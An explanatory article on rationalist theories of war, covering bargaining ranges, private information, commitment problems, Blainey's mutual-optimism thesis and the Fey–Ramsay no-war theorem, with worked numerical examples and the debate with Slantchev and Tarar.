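# Mutual Optimism, Private Information and Rationalist Explanations of War

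## Why war between rational states needs explaining

Rationalist explanations of war explain how two states can end up fighting even though the leaders on both sides weigh costs against benefits and choose what serves them best. This is a puzzle because war costs both sides a great deal and both know it beforehand. The explanations belong to the study of international relations and borrow most of their tools from economics, especially bargaining theory. One well-known explanation is mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do so well in a war that their estimates cannot both be right. A competing explanation is that a state cannot rely on a rival's promise when no higher authority can enforce it.

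The First World War killed more than 15 million people, and three of the leaders who took their countries into it lost power, according to *Why Are There Wars?*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter. Incompatible aims alone do not explain why states fight. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 partly to seize its southern oil fields, and the war ended in stalemate eight years and at least a million casualties later. The oil explains why the two governments were in dispute, but not why they could not have agreed on something like that stalemate in 1980. Disputes are also far more common than wars. In most years since 1820, only a small percentage of states has been fighting another state.

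Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, write that scholars long explained wars only by what the aggressor wanted, such as territory, prestige or empire. Scholars who take the newer approach treat war as a failure of bargaining. They try to explain why a side that will clearly lose does not give in at the start, and why armies that will fight to a standstill do not settle before the slaughter. Lake and Wan think the newer approach has won, and their evidence is that it has displaced the old one in widely used textbooks. That evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, since Lake co-wrote the textbook they cite.

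The newer approach took its usual form from Fearon (1995), *Rationalist explanations for war*, which starts from the fact that after any war both sides would have done better to reach the same result without fighting. Even a winner that gains more than it loses would have gained more still by getting the same land without a war. Leaders know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting, so they have a reason to look for such an agreement, and the question is what stops them from finding it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle. Fighting destroys resources, so some division of what existed before the war would usually have given each side more than it ends up with.

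### The bargaining range

Simple arithmetic shows that such a division exists. Suppose two states dispute a good worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. The challenger wants to change the current division, and the holder benefits from it. A peaceful division gives the challenger a share x and the holder 1 − x.

If they fight, the winner takes everything. The challenger wins with probability p. War costs the challenger c1 and the holder c2, in the same units as the good. So the challenger can expect

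p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c1 = p − c1

from fighting, and by the same reasoning the holder can expect 1 − p − c2.

The challenger prefers a peaceful share to war whenever x is greater than p − c1. The holder prefers peace whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c2, which rearranges to x less than p + c2. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − c1 and p + c2 to fighting, and this interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is c1 + c2, the total cost of the war, so the range is not empty if fighting costs anything.

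Suppose the challenger's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to the challenger and 0.3 to the holder, for a total of 0.8, because fighting destroys 0.2. The challenger will accept any share above 0.5 and the holder will give up any share below 0.7, so the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. At a division of 0.6, each side is better off by 0.1 than it would be fighting. In Fearon's version with money, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

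Costs in this model are relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have high values of c1 and c2 even if a war between them would do only modest damage.

A change in relative strength shifts the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, but doesn't widen it. If the challenger's probability of winning, p, rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the costs of war stay the same, the range moves from 0.5–0.7 to 0.7–0.9. On this reasoning, a stronger challenger should get a better deal but is no more likely to fight, contrary to the intuition that strong states attack because they can.

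The initial division also matters. A challenger that already has 0.55 does better by keeping it than by fighting, because war is worth 0.5 to it. A challenger that has only 0.4 is what Powell calls dissatisfied, because it expects more from war. The holder can still avoid war by conceding another 0.1, which leaves it with 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it would expect from fighting. In the version Fearon uses, the challenger moves first and takes what it wants, so it does best to raise its share to 0.7, the most the holder will accept without fighting. The two sides still have plenty to bargain over, since the challenger wants a share near 0.7 and the holder wants to keep that share near 0.5.

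### What the result assumes

The model assumes that the two sides can divide the good anywhere they like. If they can't, there may be no feasible division inside the bargaining range. A throne, for instance, goes wholly to one claimant, so the only possible divisions are 0 and 1, and neither lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, and states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, though the war still happened. Where only two outcomes are possible, the parties can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the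 Spanish throne, and nobody seems to have proposed that the candidates alternate. Fearon argues that domestic politics, rather than the nature of a throne, ruled that out.

Powell argues that two sides can bargain even over a good that nobody can divide. They could hold a draw that gives the challenger the whole good with probability 0.6. The draw is worth 0.6 to the challenger and 0.4 to the holder, which both prefer to war. But the loser may refuse to hand over the good, so Powell treats indivisible issues as a commitment problem, in which states may not keep their promises.

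A second assumption is that leaders do not love risk, meaning that they like a guaranteed half at least as much as a coin toss for the whole. If both leaders love risk enough, there may be no fixed division that both prefer to war. Suppose each leader values a share at its square, so that half is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. With the same odds and costs as before, the challenger insists on about 0.71 and the holder will give up no more than about 0.45. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and thinks few have existed, though Hitler may have been one. If leaders dislike risk, the range of divisions that both prefer to war is wider than in the basic model.

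The model also assumes that each state has one leader, whose gains and losses are the country's own. If they differ from the country's, the leader may choose a war that is bad for the country. Suppose the challenger's leader expects personal glory worth 0.3 from fighting. He will now accept no less than 0.8, but the holder will still give up no more than 0.7. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, measure this bias by comparing the leader's share of the gains from war with his share of what the country puts at risk. If the two shares are equal in both countries, and the countries can enforce a deal, some payment always prevents war. If the shares differ enough, sometimes no payment can, even though both sides know the odds exactly. Fearon leaves such leaders out of his article, though he says he thinks they are very important in practice.

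The number of states also matters. *The Reasons for Wars*, a survey by Jackson and Morelli (2009), gives the example of three equally strong countries, any two of which could defeat the third with few losses. No division the three could agree on is stable, because two of them can always do better by joining forces against the third.

### Why the older answers fall short

Fearon finds that most of the usual explanations for war do not explain why states fight when a deal would leave both sides better off. One of the most common was anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could make and enforce law. Kenneth Waltz, whose work did most to spread the idea, wrote that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Fearon agrees that anarchy sets international politics apart from life inside a well-ordered country. But the lack of a higher authority explains only why states are free to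 fight, not why they would choose war over such a deal.

Another answer was that a state goes to war when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. The dissatisfied challenger above fits this description, since it has 0.4 and war is worth 0.5 to it. But both the challenger and the holder still prefer any settlement in the range to war. If they agree on p, they also cannot both expect to gain by fighting, because the shares in any peaceful division add up to 1 and the two values of war add up to only 0.8.

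The third answer, miscalculation, does at least address the question. The two sides may disagree about their relative strength, which is how wars usually begin according to the historian Geoffrey Blainey. Or one side may misjudge the other's resolve, meaning how much cost and risk it will bear over the issue in dispute. Suppose both agree that p is 0.6, and the challenger believes that war would cost the holder 0.1. The challenger demands 0.68, which is below the 0.7 it thinks the holder would concede. But the holder values the territory so highly that its cost of war, relative to the stakes, is only 0.02. It will concede no more than 0.62, so it fights.

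Wars like that plainly could happen, but Fearon argues that this account doesn't explain why the challenger did not ask first. Two leaders who want to avoid a pointless war, and who know they may be wrong about each other, have good reason to share what they know. If they did so honestly, they would find the range of settlements that both prefer to war.

### Private information, broken promises and shared beliefs

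Fearon accepts two mechanisms as complete answers. One combines private information with an incentive to misrepresent it. Private information is what one side knows about its strength, costs or plans and the other does not. Resolve is a standard example. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer, in the talk summarised in NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), defined it as the ability to stand firm while others back down, and stressed that it matters so much because nobody can observe it directly. States have an incentive to misrepresent private information because they gain in bargaining by bluffing or concealing what they know. A holder that would give up 0.7 has good reason to say it will fight over anything past 0.55. A holder that really would fight has good reason to say the same, so the challenger learns nothing from the claim.

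Fearon finds this in the July 1914 crisis. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

An example from Jackson and Morelli's survey shows how private information can prevent a settlement even when nobody makes a mistake. A challenger is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.75 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.25 chance, and only the challenger knows which. War costs each side 0.05 of the value of the prize. To be certain of peace, the holder must offer at least 0.70, the least a strong challenger would accept. A weak challenger would pose as strong and get the same offer, so the holder would keep at most 0.30. If the holder fights instead, it wins half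 the time on average and can expect 0.45, so it will not offer 0.70 to every challenger. If it offers less, a strong challenger goes to war.

Fearon's other mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. This can happen even when the two sides know everything about each other. Suppose they could settle today at 0.6, but both can see that p will soon rise to 0.8. War will then be worth 0.7 to the challenger, so the holder has little reason to trust its promise to stay content with 0.6. The holder may prefer to fight now, while its odds are better. This is the reasoning behind preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Fearon brings anarchy back into the explanation here, because a court that could hold the challenger to its promise would remove the problem.

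Arguments about the first mechanism rely on a common prior, the assumption that two people would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Fearon takes this assumption from the game theorist John Harsanyi and treats it as part of what "rational" means. Under this assumption, two rational governments that disagree about p must have different information.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the opening example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student arrives in class knowing that the teacher will be late, and each may think that she alone knows it. Once one of them says so aloud, each also knows that the rest know. Similarly, if a government's spies have copied a rival's war plan and the rival has not noticed, both governments know the plan, but it is not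 common knowledge between them. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have a common prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. If each merely knows the other's estimate, the two can still differ.

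## The case that wars begin in disagreement about relative strength

Blainey (1973), in *The Causes of War*, concluded from a survey of wars since about 1700 that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength and usually end when fighting has brought them to agree. His account focuses on how leaders think power is distributed, which may differ from how it is actually distributed. When two governments bargain over borders, trade concessions or spheres of influence, each decides what to accept by estimating what it could get by force. If the estimates conflict, each side demands more than the other will give, so the talks fail and both sides expect to do better by fighting.

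Blainey compares diplomats to merchants who have no accepted currency. Copper traders can find a price near the point where supply meets demand, but diplomacy is closer to barter in a bazaar, and sometimes the buying and selling prices are too far apart for any sale. He also compares a diplomatic crisis to a currency crisis. A government with an overvalued currency can see the problem in its monthly trade figures and eventually has to act. A government that overrates its own power has no such figures. It may for years concede less than it would lose in a war, and it suffers no consequences until a rival decides to fight.

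Blainey thinks that attributing a war to a breakdown in diplomacy, as historians often do, explains about as much as saying that the end of winter led to spring. In his view, the same conflicting estimates of relative strength made the talks fail and made both governments willing to fight. He adds that this disagreement matters only between states that have something to bargain over. Prussia and Afghanistan probably held contradictory views of their own bargaining power in the nineteenth century, but this did not lead to war. Prussia and France also held contradictory views, and in 1870 each went to war fairly confident of winning.

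Blainey writes that war "is a dispute about the measurement of power". A decisive war settles the dispute because both sides then agree about who is stronger, even if they still argue about the margin. He therefore argues that peace is firmest when one side is clearly ahead, contrary to the old belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace. The inconclusive wars of the eighteenth century fit this argument. The treaty that ended the War of the Austrian Succession in 1748 mostly restored the previous situation, and the next general war came eight years later. After Napoleon's decisive defeat in 1815, Europe had a long peace.

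The pattern is looser than those examples suggest. Blainey counts the First World War among the most decisive of the past three centuries, yet Europe was at war again within 21 years. Lehmann's *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's 2025 edition, calls Germany's defeat in that war indecisive and so treats the case as support for Blainey. The rule is hard to test if the same war can be classed as either decisive or indecisive. Blainey's own explanation is that agreement about relative strength seldom lasts a generation, because memories of defeat fade, new leaders blame the old ones, and alliances and armies change, as when Germany rearmed in the 1930s.

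If conflicting estimates cause wars, better knowledge should prevent them. The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in 1904, in a passage Blainey quotes, that exact knowledge of the two sides' comparative strength would be the surest way to prevent a war, but that very often they can get that knowledge only by fighting.

### When disagreement rules out a deal

Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, treats the end of a war as the result of rational calculation on both sides. Unless both believe that a settlement would make them better off, they go on fighting. The same test applies before a war starts. Let a be the challenger's estimate of its own chance of winning, and b the holder's estimate of its own. The challenger then expects a − c1 from war and the holder expects b − c2. The shares in any peaceful division add up to 1, so no division can satisfy both sides when

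(a − c1) + (b − c2) > 1, or equivalently a + b > 1 + c1 + c2.

Suppose the challenger puts its chance of winning at 0.75, the holder puts its own at 0.60, and war costs each side 0.1. The challenger will refuse any share below 0.65. The holder thinks the challenger has only a 0.40 chance of winning, so it will concede no more than 0.50. No share satisfies both sides, because their estimates add up to 1.35, which is more than 1 plus the combined costs, or 1.2. In Fearon's $100 example, where fighting costs each player $20, two players who are both certain of winning would each expect $80 from fighting, and no split gives both of them that much.

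Two sides can disagree about their relative strength and still settle. Suppose the challenger puts its chance of winning at 0.65, the holder puts its own at 0.45, and war would cost each side 0.10 of the value of the prize. The estimates add up to 1.10, so at least one is wrong. But the challenger will accept any share above 0.55 and the holder will concede any share below 0.65, a range half as wide as it would be if they agreed. Disagreement rules out every deal only when it outweighs the combined costs of war, so it takes a large disagreement to start a very destructive war this way. War can also start when only one side thinks it will probably win. If war costs each side only 0.02, estimates of 0.55 and 0.50 are enough to rule out a deal.

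*Rationalist Theories of War*, a set of lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), splits the disagreement into how much the two sides' beliefs about the challenger's strength differ and how much that strength affects its chance of winning. Suppose a strong challenger would have a 0.75 chance of winning and a weak one a 0.25 chance, and neither side is sure which the challenger is. The challenger thinks it is 80% likely to be strong, and the holder thinks it is 20% likely, a difference of 0.6. Being strong rather than weak raises the chance of winning by 0.5. The product, 0.3, is the difference between the challenger's estimate of its chance of winning, 0.65, and the holder's estimate, 0.35. This is more than the combined costs of fighting, 0.2, so there is no deal both sides would accept.

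Disagreement is more dangerous when the strong and weak cases are further apart. If the challenger's chances of winning in the two cases were 0.55 and 0.40, the two sides' estimates could differ by at most 0.15, and a deal would always exist. But an untested weapon might give the challenger a 0.95 chance of winning if it works and a 0.05 chance if it fails. A difference of 0.25 between the two sides' estimates of the chance that it works would then be enough to rule out a deal.

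### Why the two sides do not simply exchange facts

Blainey attributed much of the disagreement about relative strength to national moods and wishful thinking. A theory of war between rational states needs a different explanation, and if the states share a common prior, the explanation has to be private information. But Fearon points out that a rational leader knows any estimate made without the rival's information is suspect, so the theory must also explain why the two sides don't share what they know.

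One obstacle is bluffing. If the holder believed the challenger's claims about its strength, it would concede 0.65 to a challenger that claimed to be strong and 0.15 to one that claimed to be weak, so a weak challenger would gain 0.50 by lying. The holder therefore ignores such claims, even when they are true.

A state can sometimes show that it isn't bluffing by offering proof of its strength. Slantchev suggests that a government could hold military exercises, debate its defence budget in public or let the rival see where its troops are. A badly trained army can't fake a good exercise. But the rival can also use what it sees to prepare a better attack or defence, which reduces the strong state's advantage. Fearon makes the same point about Japan in 1904, which knew the quality of its army far better than Russia did but could not have explained how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.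 Letting the rival check a claim therefore defeats a bluff, but a state that would lose its advantage by being checked needs a different remedy.

The two motives can conflict within the same government. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, shows that a strong state wants its rival to believe in its strength during bargaining but to underestimate it if war breaks out. It may therefore pretend to be weak, even though this gets it a worse settlement. His main example is China in 1950, which secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. American officials had looked for signs that China would fight and, finding none, concluded that it would not. A rival that allows for such concealment can't infer much from a lack of signals, so the uncertainty is worse than if only weak states had something to hide.

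Leaders sometimes hide information for reasons that have little to do with the battlefield. According to Fearon, the German chancellor in July 1914 hid how firmly he was backing Austria, partly because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, he also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do.

### A final offer to a challenger of unknown strength

This explains why two sides might keep disagreeing, but not how their disagreement leads to war. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) argue that Blainey and most of those who followed him left this step out, and they supply it using a model that was already standard in the field. They were replying to Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who hold that mutual optimism cannot lead rational leaders to war.

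In the model, the holder makes the challenger one final offer of a share, and the challenger accepts it or goes to war. If the holder knows the challenger's chance of winning, p, it offers exactly p − c1, what war is worth to the challenger. The challenger accepts, and there is no war.

Now suppose the challenger knows whether it is strong, with a chance ph of winning, or weak, with a lower chance pw. The holder knows only that it is strong with probability q. Suppose too that the challenger has so little at present that it would rather fight than leave things as they are, even if it is weak. A strong challenger accepts ph − c1 or more, and a weak one accepts pw − c1 or more. The holder has two sensible offers:

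- The high offer, ph − c1, which either challenger accepts. The holder keeps 1 − ph + c1 and is certain of peace.
- The low offer, pw − c1, which only a weak challenger accepts. The holder keeps 1 − pw + c1 if the challenger is weak. If it is strong, there is a war, which is worth 1 − ph − c2 to the holder.

Compare what the holder stands to gain and lose by choosing the low offer. If the challenger is weak, the holder saves itself an unnecessary concession of ph − pw. If the challenger is strong, the holder loses c1 + c2, because it could have settled and has to fight instead. The low offer is at least as good when

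(1 − q)(ph − pw) ≥ q(c1 + c2).

Solving for q gives the threshold k:

q ≤ k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + c1 + c2).

With ph = 0.75, pw = 0.25 and costs of 0.1 each, k is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. The high offer is 0.65 and leaves the holder with 0.35. The low offer is 0.15 and leaves the holder with 0.85 if the challenger accepts and 0.15 if the challenger fights. If the holder thinks the two kinds of challenger are equally likely, the low offer leaves it with 0.50 on average. This is more than 0.35, so the holder makes the low offer despite an even chance of war. This is the risk-return trade-off, in which a tougher offer gives the holder more if the challenger accepts it but may lead to war. The table gives the outcome in each case.

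| Holder's belief that the challenger is strong | Challenger is weak | Challenger is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.71 | Offer of 0.65, accepted | Offer of 0.65, accepted |
| Below 0.71 | Offer of 0.15, accepted | Offer of 0.15, refused: war |

Slantchev and Tarar call the holder optimistic when q is below k, and the challenger optimistic when it is strong. Under these definitions, war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic. They also stress that war requires a decision by each side, since the holder could have guaranteed peace by making the high offer and the challenger could have guaranteed it by accepting the low one.

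Some of these holders are hardly optimistic. One that puts q at 0.70 believes that it is probably facing a strong challenger and that its own chance of winning is only 0.40. It still makes the low offer, because that is worth 0.36 on average and the high offer is worth 0.35. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning, 0.75 and 0.40, add up to 1.15. Because that is less than 1.2, both sides would prefer some divisions to fighting, given what each believes. They miss those divisions because the holder is trying for a better one. With these numbers, the estimates rule out every deal only when q is below 0.60. When q is between 0.60 and 0.71, war comes entirely from the holder's gamble on the low offer.

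Higher costs make the gamble less attractive. If war cost each side 0.25, k would fall to 0.5, and if it cost 0.05, k would rise to about 0.83. However costly war is, k never reaches zero, so a holder that is confident enough of facing a weak challenger will always make the low offer. If the holder's belief is accurate, the chance of war equals q for as long as the holder makes that offer. It rises with q to about 0.71, then drops straight to zero when the holder switches to the high offer.

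One objection is that a real government could make a second offer. Once a strong challenger has refused 0.15, the holder knows that the challenger is strong and would gladly raise the offer to 0.65, but the model's rules don't allow it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that the holder's wish to make an offer the strong challenger would accept depends on there being only two kinds of challenger. Suppose there are three, with chances of winning of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and the holder thinks them equally likely. Its best first offer is still 0.15. After a refusal, it knows that the challenger is not the weakest kind, but the other two remain equally likely. If it unexpectedly got to make one more, final offer, it would offer 0.40, which is worth 0.375 to it on average, rather than the safe 0.65, which leaves it with 0.35. The strongest challenger would refuse again. The second chance has to be unexpected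 because a weak challenger that saw it coming might also refuse the first offer and wait.

### Signals that inform because they risk war

The challenger can try to show that it is strong before the holder makes an offer, and Slantchev and Tarar think this is the second way mutual optimism can lead to war. Talk does not work, for the reasons above, so the challenger needs a costly signal, an act that a bluffer would find too expensive or risky to copy. The usual signals, which Fearon lists, are building weapons, mobilising the army, signing an alliance, supporting troops in another country, and making public threats that a leader would be embarrassed at home to abandon.

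Expense alone may not be enough to make a signal credible. Suppose the holder settles at 0.75 with a challenger it believes to be strong and at 0.25 with one it believes to be weak. A weak challenger would gain 0.50 by passing for strong. A strong challenger offered only 0.25 could fight instead, and war is worth 0.65 to it, so being recognised as strong adds only 0.10. If mobilising simply cost money, a price high enough to deter the weak challenger would be five times what the strong one was willing to pay, and neither would send the signal.

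A risk of war can distinguish strong challengers from weak ones because the strong have less to lose by fighting. Suppose that after a challenger mobilises, war breaks out with probability r before the two sides can settle. Either type gets 0.75 from a settlement, but in a war the strong challenger gets 0.65 and the weak one gets 0.15. Mobilising is therefore worth 0.75 − 0.60r on average to the weak challenger, which does better to admit its weakness and take 0.25 when r is above about 0.83. At that level of risk, mobilising is still worth about 0.67 to the strong challenger, slightly more than the 0.65 it would get by going straight to war.

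In this example, the holder can believe a mobilisation only if it carries a five-in-six chance of war. The risk must be this high because a successful bluff would gain the challenger a lot and the cost of war is low. If war cost the challenger 0.5 instead of 0.1, a risk of one half would be enough. But the risk can't be zero, because a weak challenger would then mobilise too.

Fearon concludes that costly signals will not in general remove the danger of war by miscalculation, and may even increase it. Slantchev and Tarar describe how this can happen when both sides start out very optimistic. Each tries to lower the other's expectations by doing something dangerous, and both can end up committed to fighting. They also note that war can result when a state thinks its rival is weak and, because military preparations are expensive, prepares too little to make a strong rival back down.

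War itself can also serve as the signal. Fearon suggests that a rising state may seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise, and that a state that appears to be declining may do the same to show that it has kept more of its strength than they think. In both cases the government fights because others would not believe a signal that was less damaging to send.

### What happens when the estimates converge

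If disagreement starts a war, fighting should gradually remove the disagreement. In Slantchev's account, a strong side tends to do better in battle, and both sides can see the results. The other side lowers its expectations and demands less, until the bargaining range reappears and the two can stop fighting. Slantchev borrows Blainey's phrase "stinging ice of reality" for what corrects their expectations. This process also explains why most wars end while the losing side could still fight on.

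The final-offer model gives a rough idea of how quickly the holder learns from fighting. Suppose the holder initially sees a 20% chance that the challenger is strong, and that a strong challenger wins three battles in four while a weak one wins one in four. The holder should raise its estimate to 43% after the challenger's first victory, 69% after a second and 87% after a third. If the costs of further fighting are the same as before, the holder would make the high offer once its estimate passed 71%, which happens only after the third victory. A defeat for the challenger would cancel one of its victories, so luck can keep a war going well after a better-informed holder would have settled.

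Wittman's analysis implies that reducing the hostilities may make a settlement less likely and so prolong the war. One way this could happen is that milder fighting lowers the costs of war, so the same disagreement about relative strength can more easily outweigh them and prevent a deal.

The view also predicts that, in peacetime, anything that increases disagreement about relative power raises the chance of war and anything that reduces it lowers the chance. Sharon (1996) makes this point in *The Merchants of Mesopotamia and the Causes of the Persian Gulf War*, a US Army monograph that applies Blainey's theory to Iraq. In the first example above, the challenger's estimate of 0.75 and the holder's of 0.60 left no deal that both would accept. If the holder lowered its estimate of its own chance to 0.40, it would concede up to 0.70, and the challenger would accept anything over 0.65, so a narrow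 range of deals would open. If the challenger then lowered its own estimate to 0.65, the range would run from 0.55 to 0.70. If they agreed completely, the range would be 0.2 wide, the full cost of the war, and it would be wider still if both sides were too pessimistic.

By this arithmetic the two estimates have to match but need not be accurate. Suppose the challenger's true chance of winning is 0.8 and both governments believe it is 0.6. They can settle anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and the settlement is safe until one of them learns the true figure. Even a shared estimate of strength may not prevent war, because the two sides can still misjudge each other's resolve. Fearon uses this point against Blainey's stronger claim that states which agree about their relative power are very unlikely to fight.

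In the final-offer model, a holder that learned which kind of challenger it faced would offer 0.65 to a strong one and 0.15 to a weak one. Both would accept, and there would be no war. But a weak challenger that the holder had taken for strong would then get 0.15 instead of 0.65, so it has good reason to hide its weakness.

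## The case that rational leaders cannot fight out of mutual optimism

By the time a war starts, each government knows that its rival is also willing to fight. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that a rational government should treat this as bad news about its own chances, because a rival that chooses to fight probably has good reasons to. They conclude that once both governments allow for this, at least one will prefer to settle, so mutual optimism cannot explain a war between rational states.

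### The dice game

Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then announce simultaneously whether they want to bet. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, or nothing if they tie, and each player also pays a small cost of less than 1/6. If either declines, neither wins or pays anything.

Suppose Alice thinks only about her own number and treats Bob's as equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. A 4 beats three of those numbers and loses to two, so the bet is worth 1/6 to her on average, which is more than the cost. So she bets with a 4, 5 or 6 and declines with anything lower. If Bob thinks the same way, they bet on a quarter of all rolls.

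But the bet happens only if Bob agrees, and he agrees only with a 4 or better. So Alice should consider what her number is worth against a 4, 5 or 6. The table gives the bet's average value to her, before the cost, as she narrows down which numbers Bob would bet on.

| Alice's number | Bob has any number | Bob has 4, 5 or 6 | Bob has 5 or 6 | Bob has 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1/6 | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
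| 5 | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 6 | +5/6 | +2/3 | +1/2 | 0 |

With a 4, Alice can at best tie, so she declines. Bob reasons the same way, which leaves only a 5 or a 6 worth betting on. Against those numbers a 5 can at best tie, so both players decline with a 5. A 6 cannot lose, but only another 6 would now bet against it, and both players would pay the cost for a certain tie, so the bet never takes place.

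Fey and Ramsay compare the die to a secret report on the quality of a country's troops or the reliability of its allies. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory worth 1. Each state's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only its own government knows which. Armies of equal quality each win half the time, a strong army beats a weak one nine times in ten, and war costs each side 0.05. A state with a strong army puts its chance of winning at 0.70, so war is worth 0.65 to it, more than the half it already has. If both armies are strong, both governments would rather fight than keep what they have, and their estimated chances of winning add up to 1.40.

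Now suppose that war happens only if both governments choose it. A state with a weak army won't choose war, which is worth only 0.25 to it. Any war would therefore be between two strong armies with even chances, and would be worth 0.45 to each side. A government that works this out keeps its half instead of fighting. The estimate of 0.70 was a correct average over all possible rivals, but it included easy victories over weak armies that would have refused to fight.

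This reasoning is demanding because each leader must trust the other to follow it too. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) shows that leaders on both sides will overrate war if they overlook the link between a rival's strength and its actions.

### The no-war theorem

Fey and Ramsay prove that the same result holds for any crisis that meets these conditions:

- The two governments have a common prior.
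- Each government's information is consistent. It never rules out the true situation, and the government draws every conclusion that the information supports, including conclusions from a report that fails to arrive.
- War is a public event, meaning that both governments know when it is about to happen.
- War happens only if both governments stand firm. Either one can bring about a settlement instead.
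- The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts, including secret ones, but not on how either government behaved in the crisis.
- War costs both sides something, and a settlement divides the whole prize between them.

Under these conditions, war does not occur in any equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each government, in which neither could do better by changing only its own plan.

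The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a war could happen, and let W be the set of situations in which the two plans lead to war.

1. Both governments know when war is about to happen, so each can tell whether the true situation is in W. What a government may not know is which of the situations in W it faces.
2. Whatever a government knows inside W, it has chosen to stand firm when it could have settled. Its expected chance of winning must therefore be at least as large as its expected share of the settlement plus its expected cost of war.
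3. If that is true for each thing the government might know inside W, it is also true on average over the whole of W. The same goes for the other government.
4. Both averages cover the same situations and use the same prior, so they can be added together. The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares of the settlement. The sum says that 1 is at least as large as 1 plus the combined costs of war.

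That is impossible if war costs anything, so W must be empty. In the example of the two armies, the estimate of 0.70 fails at the third step because it is an average over every rival a strong state might face, while W contains only the rivals that would fight.

The result does not depend on how the two sides negotiate, because the settlement can be the outcome of any bargaining procedure. It holds whether the governments decide at the same time or one after the other. It also holds under some kinds of bias in how leaders handle information, though it can fail if they start from different prior beliefs.

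Fey and Ramsay say they chose the conditions about settlement to isolate mutual optimism, not because every crisis meets them. If one government could not avoid a war it did not want, the war might have some other cause. For example, the settlement terms could depend on behaviour, so that a state that stands firm against one that negotiates gets the whole prize. With even odds and moderate costs of war, each state would then do better to stand firm whatever its rival did. Both would fight, even if they knew everything about each other.

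The theorem builds on Aumann's proof that two people with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. Economists had already used the same idea to derive no-trade theorems, which hold that it cannot be common knowledge between two people that both expect to gain from trading a risky asset. A well-informed stranger's eagerness to sell you shares is a reason not to buy them. Fey and Ramsay's theorem requires only the war itself to be common knowledge, so the two governments, unlike the people in Aumann's proof, need not know each other's estimates.

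### Peace on terms worse than war

Slantchev and Tarar accept that war cannot occur under these conditions, but they attribute this to the condition that either government can bring about a settlement, not to anything about mutual optimism. Suppose each side would win half the time and war costs each 0.25, so that war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives the holder 0.80 and the challenger 0.20, and both sides know all of this. The challenger would rather fight, but if it stands firm, the holder chooses the settlement and the challenger gets 0.20.

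Nobody in this example is uncertain about anything, yet the model produces peace where a real challenger would attack. A state can usually avoid war by conceding enough, but it cannot normally stop an attack by announcing that it prefers to negotiate on terms the attacker rejects. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that the theorem's result comes from assuming that states have this power to impose peace. In a simple version of the model, they find that dropping either this assumption or the rule that behaviour cannot affect the terms makes war possible again, given enough optimism.

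They also think the comparison with trade is misleading. An investor who dislikes a deal can decline it and keep what she has without being punished, but a threatened state cannot. The two settings also differ in what people gain by hiding information. A trader with good information wants to look weak so that others will trade with her. A trader with bad information has no reason to pretend that she wants to trade, so her willingness is a reliable sign that she expects to profit.

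In a crisis, a weak state has a reason to bluff. Slantchev and Tarar compare agreeing to a war to a handshake. A state that holds out its hand may be strong, or it may be bluffing in the hope that the other side will make concessions instead of shaking it. Like a mobilisation, the gesture is informative only if it risks war, so governments can't safely rule out weak rivals one step at a time, as Alice and Bob rule out low numbers.

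### The hotline

Fey and Ramsay anticipated the objection that the final-offer model already shows how private information leads to war. They say that such a war occurs because the model's rules do not let the holder raise its offer after a refusal. If two countries with a hotline know that they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept.

Slantchev and Tarar tested the idea by adding a hotline to the model. After each refusal, the holder can either let the refusal stand, which means war, or make another offer. Suppose the challenger has 0.10 at the start, and war is worth 0.65 to a strong challenger and 0.15 to a weak one. The holder has 0.90, and war is worth at most 0.65 to it, so it will never let a refusal stand. Since making another offer is enough to prevent war, the holder has no reason to offer more than 0.10. The division therefore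 never changes, whatever the holder believes, and even a strong challenger keeps 0.10 forever although it would get 0.65 by fighting. Slantchev and Tarar call this outcome silly and argue from it that a model of a crisis needs some point after which talking no longer prevents war.

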